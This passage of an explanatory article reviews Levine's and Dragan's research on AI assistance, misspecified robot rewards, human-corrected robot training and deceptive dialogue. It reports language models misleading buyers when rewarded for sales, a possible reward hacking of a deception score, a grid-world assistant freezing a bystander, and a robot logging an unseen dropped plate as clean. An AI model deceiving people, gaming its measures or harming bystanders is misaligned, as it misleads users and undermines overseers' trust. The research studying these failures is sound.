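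The method, Empower, cuts a finished program at a random point. Given only the code before the cut, a language model estimates the probability of the code that originally followed, at each possible length. The algorithm keeps the longest stretch of that code whose probability stays above a threshold, 2^(−η), and trains the assistant to write it and then stop. For example, η = 0.32 gives a threshold of about 0.8. If the next four tokens (pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens.

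The method is only loosely connected to empowerment. In practice, it teaches a model to stop when it becomes unsure. The rationale is that a predictable action can have little measured influence on the future, so the assistant takes over text when writing it would not have empowered the person. But the training never measures how much influence the person has afterwards.

The main experiments used 554 competitive programming problems. A large language model simulated the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding its own code. The same model had generated the solutions used to train the assistants, so training needed no human-written code. The table shows the share of problems solved with each assistant. The baselines were untrained assistants, with or without a length limit, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

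| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | With Empower | With the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower led in every row, though its lead in the fifth is about the size of the margin of error. The paper's abstract reports a 192% improvement over a trained baseline. But with Llama as both programmer and assistant, the trained baselines did worse than an untrained assistant, so Empower's gain over the best alternative was smaller. The comparison did not include the programmer working alone, so it's unclear how much any of the assistants helped. Acceptance rate was a poor guide to usefulness. In the fourth row's setting,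 the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens and 32% from Empower, but solved far more problems with Empower.

A double-blind study with 18 people compared Empower with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with each assistant, and 78% preferred Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person against 333. Ellis and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference in how relevant people found the suggestions, and gave no figures for whether people solved the problem more often. They also didn't compare Empower with an assistant trained on human preferences, so the coding work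 doesn't show whether empowerment or inference works better.

### When more influence does harm

People don't always want more influence. Myers and colleagues gave the example of a family that has a child and so has fewer choices of where to go on vacation. An assistant that maximized the parents' options might get in the way. The same problem arises whenever people limit themselves on purpose. If someone quitting smoking asks a household robot to lock the cigarettes away, empowerment alone gives the robot no reason to agree. The group also warned that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that takes influence away from people, and that designers must choose whom to empower.

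That choice matters because helping one person can harm another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this at the University of Washington in 400 small grid worlds (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025). Each contained a user, an assistant and a bystander whom the assistant had no instructions to help. They trained one assistant to empower the user and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence than when the assistant acted at random.

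| What the assistant could do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objection therefore applies to empowerment, but at least as strongly to inference. The gap between the two is too small to be reliable in the first two rows but clear in the others. Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so would not have helped the user. The 96% figure came from an assistant that froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowering assistant's reward calculation assumed that the bystander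 moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements. That assumption, as well as the objective, may partly explain its better record.

These are five-by-five grids with simulated people who never adapt to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. Among layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user then earned significantly less reward.

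## The 2017 safety proposal and the lab's own research since

Soon after Levine and Dragan began working together, they planned a project on what robots do when their objectives are misspecified. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts totaling $1,450,016 to Berkeley for four years of this research. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, each professor would spend about 20% of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. They intended to start with misspecified objectives but were free to change focus. Open Philanthropy also hoped to draw leading researchers into AI safety and build a pipeline of younger ones.

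### The case for experiments

In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, Levine and Dragan begin by arguing that a system becomes more capable as it gets better at pursuing its objective, even if that objective is misspecified. They suggest that the number of ways to abuse a simple hand-written reward grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

The robot arm that clears a kitchen table shows why this might be so. Its reward depends only on whether the table is empty. Suppose the plates can end up whole or broken, the floor wet or dry, and the tap on or off. There are then 2³ = 8 outcomes with an empty table, and all earn the same reward, though the engineers wanted only one. With ten such details there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. Levine and Dragan called their argument plausible but did not prove it, and a count of possible outcomes is not enough to predict which ones a robot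 will find. They concluded that researchers need experiments in environments complex enough for the problem to appear.

They posed four questions:

1. How far can current and near-future algorithms abuse or misinterpret simple instructions when a robot keeps learning in the real world?
2. What problems appear that the AI safety literature has not identified?
3. How well do existing remedies work, and what new ones would help people oversee such robots?
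4. How obvious are the failures, and do simple signs reveal them?

The controlled experiments would use tasks designed to elicit mistakes. For example, a mobile robot might have to deliver a container of liquid when emptying it first would make the trip easier. A reward for getting the container to its destination would then favor delivering it empty. Another task would require a robot to grasp a fragile object. Larger, open-ended studies would come later, with robots learning continuously in the real world and possibly interacting with people. The proposal also covered how people intervene in a robot's work and how the robot responds.

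Levine and Dragan also planned to study bias in the data that a robot collects for itself. In an earlier grasping experiment by Levine and others, a robot came to overwhelmingly prefer rubber erasers because it learned early on how to grasp them, even though its reward did not favor them. A robot that chooses its own practice can therefore develop odd habits even if its reward is sound.

The proposal included three kinds of remedy. A robot could estimate how uncertain it is, learn its reward from people, or use decision-making methods that people can inspect and control more easily. Levine and Dragan promised to test all three on real machines, and the last two with real users. They expected these experimental methods to stay useful even if future AI systems turned out very different.

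### What followed

Their later joint papers are mostly about the remedies. ReQueST, the method that collects people's feedback on imagined behavior, combines all three: an estimate of uncertainty, a learned reward, and planning with a learned model. But its experiments were simulated, and Reddy did the work at DeepMind, so the paper is hard to credit to the Berkeley project. The shared autonomy study used a real quadrotor and real people, but it did not have a deliberately flawed reward.

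None of the joint papers on shared autonomy, ReQueST or empowerment reports the emptied-container experiment, and Open Philanthropy's grant page gives no results, so it is unclear whether anyone ran it. The researchers may have tried it without publishing, reported related work elsewhere, or used their freedom to change course. The joint papers show progress on the third question, about remedies, but much less progress on how often real robots exploit bad objectives or how visible the failures are.

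Acknowledgments are not conclusive evidence of what the grant paid for. The grant could have supported some of the work in Reddy's thesis even though the thesis does not name it. Papers from the past few years are poor evidence either way, because a four-year project that began in late 2017 would have ended around 2021.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended another $775,000 to Berkeley, this time for Dragan's lab. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* does not mention Levine, but he doesn't run that lab, so the omission is weak evidence about his interest in safety.

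### Teaching robots with human corrections

RAIL's recent work on robot skills includes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms with help from a person. Luo, Xu and colleagues developed it with Levine and described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025. The tasks include inserting memory cards into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf, and knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip.

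To set up the reward, an operator first steers the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell success from failure in camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. During training, the robot receives a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.

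The robot then practices while the operator watches. If the arm gets stuck or is heading toward a failure, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse for a few steps and then lets go. The system keeps two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's practice, and puts the operator's corrections in both. Each training batch draws equally from the two, so the comparatively few human examples continue to influence training.

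A system that imitates people would learn to copy the corrections. HIL-SERL instead uses them as evidence about which actions lead to success, by moving its estimate Q(s, a) toward

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Success is worth less the longer it takes. With γ = 0.99, for instance, success after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 at the start, and success after 50 steps about 0.61. The robot therefore has a reason to become faster than its teacher.

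Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeated long interventions that finish the task, because these inflate the robot's value estimates, especially early in training. This probably happens because the robot assigns high values to bad situations when a person always rescues the arm from them.

HIL-SERL's finished policies succeeded in every test, usually 100 trials per task, while the imitation-trained policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. For most tasks, the comparison method also learned from human corrections, with the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of help, so extra human data does not explain the gap. HIL-SERL's policies also completed tasks faster, averaging 5.4 seconds against 9.6. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt onto pulleys took six hours, and imitation succeeded at that task only 2% of the time.

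The researchers also tested how much the corrections mattered by training a version without them. That version learned from 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number.

| Task | No human data | Demonstrations only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

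The robot needed corrections for the dashboard task but not for the pan. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting its movements. In Jenga whipping, where a person could hardly intervene in time, the researchers used only demonstrations.

The results are impressive, and CITRIS, a University of California research institute that counts Levine among its investigators, calls such accuracy crucial for industrial use. But the corrections are only loosely connected to alignment, because they do not change the robot's goal. Suppose an operator takes over because the arm is scraping the motherboard. The classifier gives the same reward for inserting the card whether or not the arm scrapes the board, so the robot learns to stop scraping only if that makes success quicker or more likely. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the robot would treat the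 intervention as evidence that the operator cares about the board.

The classifier is more relevant to alignment because it encodes what people count as success. If it mistakes some failures for successes, training will favor the ones the robot can reach easily. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples when the classifier made errors and added a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. They treated both as ordinary engineering. Researchers could have used the same equipment for the experiments in the 2017 proposal, by training the arm with a classifier that counts a card resting on top of its slot as a success and measuring how quickly the arm learns to leave the card there.

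### Deception as a misspecified objective

Levine has also studied flawed objectives in language models. For example, a model rewarded for making a sale may mislead the buyer if the reward doesn't include honesty. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues measured this behavior and tried to train it away in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (2025). Levine was one of three senior authors, with Natasha Jaques, who had worked on PAIRED, and Yarin Gal of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Dragan was not an author.

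The experiments used conversations between two language models. One had private information and a goal, such as persuading a buyer to view a house, and the other trusted what it heard. The remaining tasks involved nutrition advice, a charity appeal and bargaining over a set of items. Other measures counted false or deceptive statements, or recorded how much the listener's beliefs changed. The group's new measure, belief misalignment, records whether the listener ends up further from the truth:

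Misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / n

Here n is the number of statements the speaker makes. The distance adds up the listener's errors on each fact, with beliefs expressed as probabilities.

Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer starts out believing with probability 0.5 that it has one. After two misleading statements, that probability rises to 0.9, so misalignment is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. If two honest statements had lowered it to 0.1, misalignment would be (0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.2. A measure of how much the belief changed would give both conversations the same score. The new measure can also detect when a seller misleads without saying anything false.

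Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the measure of belief change and 0.58 to 0.67 for the other three. With so few conversations, its lead over belief change could easily be due to chance.

Eight models averaged 0.41 for belief misalignment without being told to deceive. The group rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so 0.41 does not mean that 41% of statements were lies. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a raw language model follow requests, had mixed effects. It reduced the smaller Llama model's score from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task, but raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that the raw model may have been too weak to sell strategically.

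To reduce deception, they proposed reinforcement learning over whole conversations that rewards completing the task and penalizes deceiving the listener. They tested this on the house task with the smaller Llama model. The table shows selected results. KTO and PPO are training algorithms.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
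| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding both task success and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarding low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11, comes from a run labeled as minimizing deception, not from one with the combined reward. Task reward fell by about a quarter in that run, which Abdulhai and colleagues did not consider a significant sacrifice. Some loss may be unavoidable, since an honest seller will persuade fewer buyers to view an unsuitable house. But supervised training on filtered conversations halved the deception score with almost no loss of task reward, so reinforcement learning was not clearly the better choice for someone who needs both low deception and high task reward.

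Prompting a model to be truthful did not work reliably. With such a prompt, Gemma, a Google model, scored 0.33, but the larger Llama model's score worsened from 0.67 to 0.75.

The 77.6% figure also depends on the same score the model was trained to reduce. That score uses a language model's estimates of the listener's beliefs, and the trained speaker may have learned to exploit mistakes in those estimates, which would be reward hacking of the safety measure. New human ratings of the trained model's conversations would be a stronger test.

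This study is closer to the 2017 proposal's first question than the robot-skills work because it examines what a system does when its goal leaves out something people care about. It also tests a remedy. It deals with conversation rather than robots. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's technology department and the US National Science Foundation funded it.

### Physical Intelligence and learning from deployment

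Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, is trying to apply robot learning far more widely than a university lab could. In September 2025, Levine told Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that his median estimate for when robots could run a household on their own was five years away. By mid-2026, the company had raised $1.07 billion and was valued at $5.6 billion, according to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*.

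In its small early deployments, one robot assembled boxes for a chocolate maker across the street and another made coffee for the staff, Levine said in an interview with Brian Heater (2026), *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*. The robots learn partly from human corrections, as in HIL-SERL, and people can also correct them in words. Some of the models write down their next step before acting, so a person can replace "pick up the plate" with "pick up the towel" and use the corrected text for training.

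Levine described a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away dirty. On a 2026 episode of the Peterman Pod, he recalled another that couldn't open a cutlery drawer and put the utensils in the oven. A third dropped a plate, drove over it, which put it out of sight, and recorded it as clean. Nothing in the story shows that the robot meant to hide the plate. Levine compared such errors to a child's and said robots need more common sense.

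The results look like the useless delivery in the 2017 proposal, but the cause may be different. A kitchen robot may not know that a plate picked up from the floor needs washing again, and a more capable model probably would. But greater capability would not correct the behavior of a robot rewarded only for moving a container. Levine's anecdotes do not include enough detail about the training to tell which explanation is right.

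When asked on the Peterman Pod about the risks of a highly capable robot model, Levine said that Stuart Russell had been discussing AI safety for more than a decade. Levine described his own company's approach as "empirical experimentation", which means releasing systems, seeing what goes right and wrong, and adjusting. He said that "the issues are real" and that AI that can act in the physical world would presumably raise more concerns than AI limited to computers. He also said he had no very satisfying answer, because it is hard to predict how society will react to the technology and use it.

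The 2017 proposal was also empirical, but it would have used controlled laboratory experiments to create the conditions for failure deliberately. Learning from deployment shows what happens in situations that no researcher thought to set up. It is easier to defend when mistakes do little harm. Levine told Patel that people would let a child wash dishes unsupervised but would not let one drive, but added that some robot tasks are safety-critical. In Imbue's 2023 conversation *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley*, he joked that a robot left to learn by trial and error at home would break the window, the dishes and then itself.

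Deployment reveals obvious failures, such as broken dishes, more reliably than failures that look like success, which is why the proposal's fourth question was how covert the problems might be. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who advocate more research on the safety of physical AI, argue that most work on the vulnerabilities of intelligent robots covers poor robustness or deliberate misuse. They worry that combining frontier models with general-purpose robots could create risks closer to the existential ones that safety researchers discuss for language models.

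Levine has said little about risks of that kind in these interviews. His conversation with Heater covered data, deployment and research, but not AI risk. The show notes for Abbeel's *Sergey Levine explains the challenges of real world robotics* mention Levine's view on "the dangers of machines not being intelligent enough", a concern that fits his later stories about plates and ovens. These remarks are too few and brief to show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, or what he thinks of Russell's proposals for preventing one.
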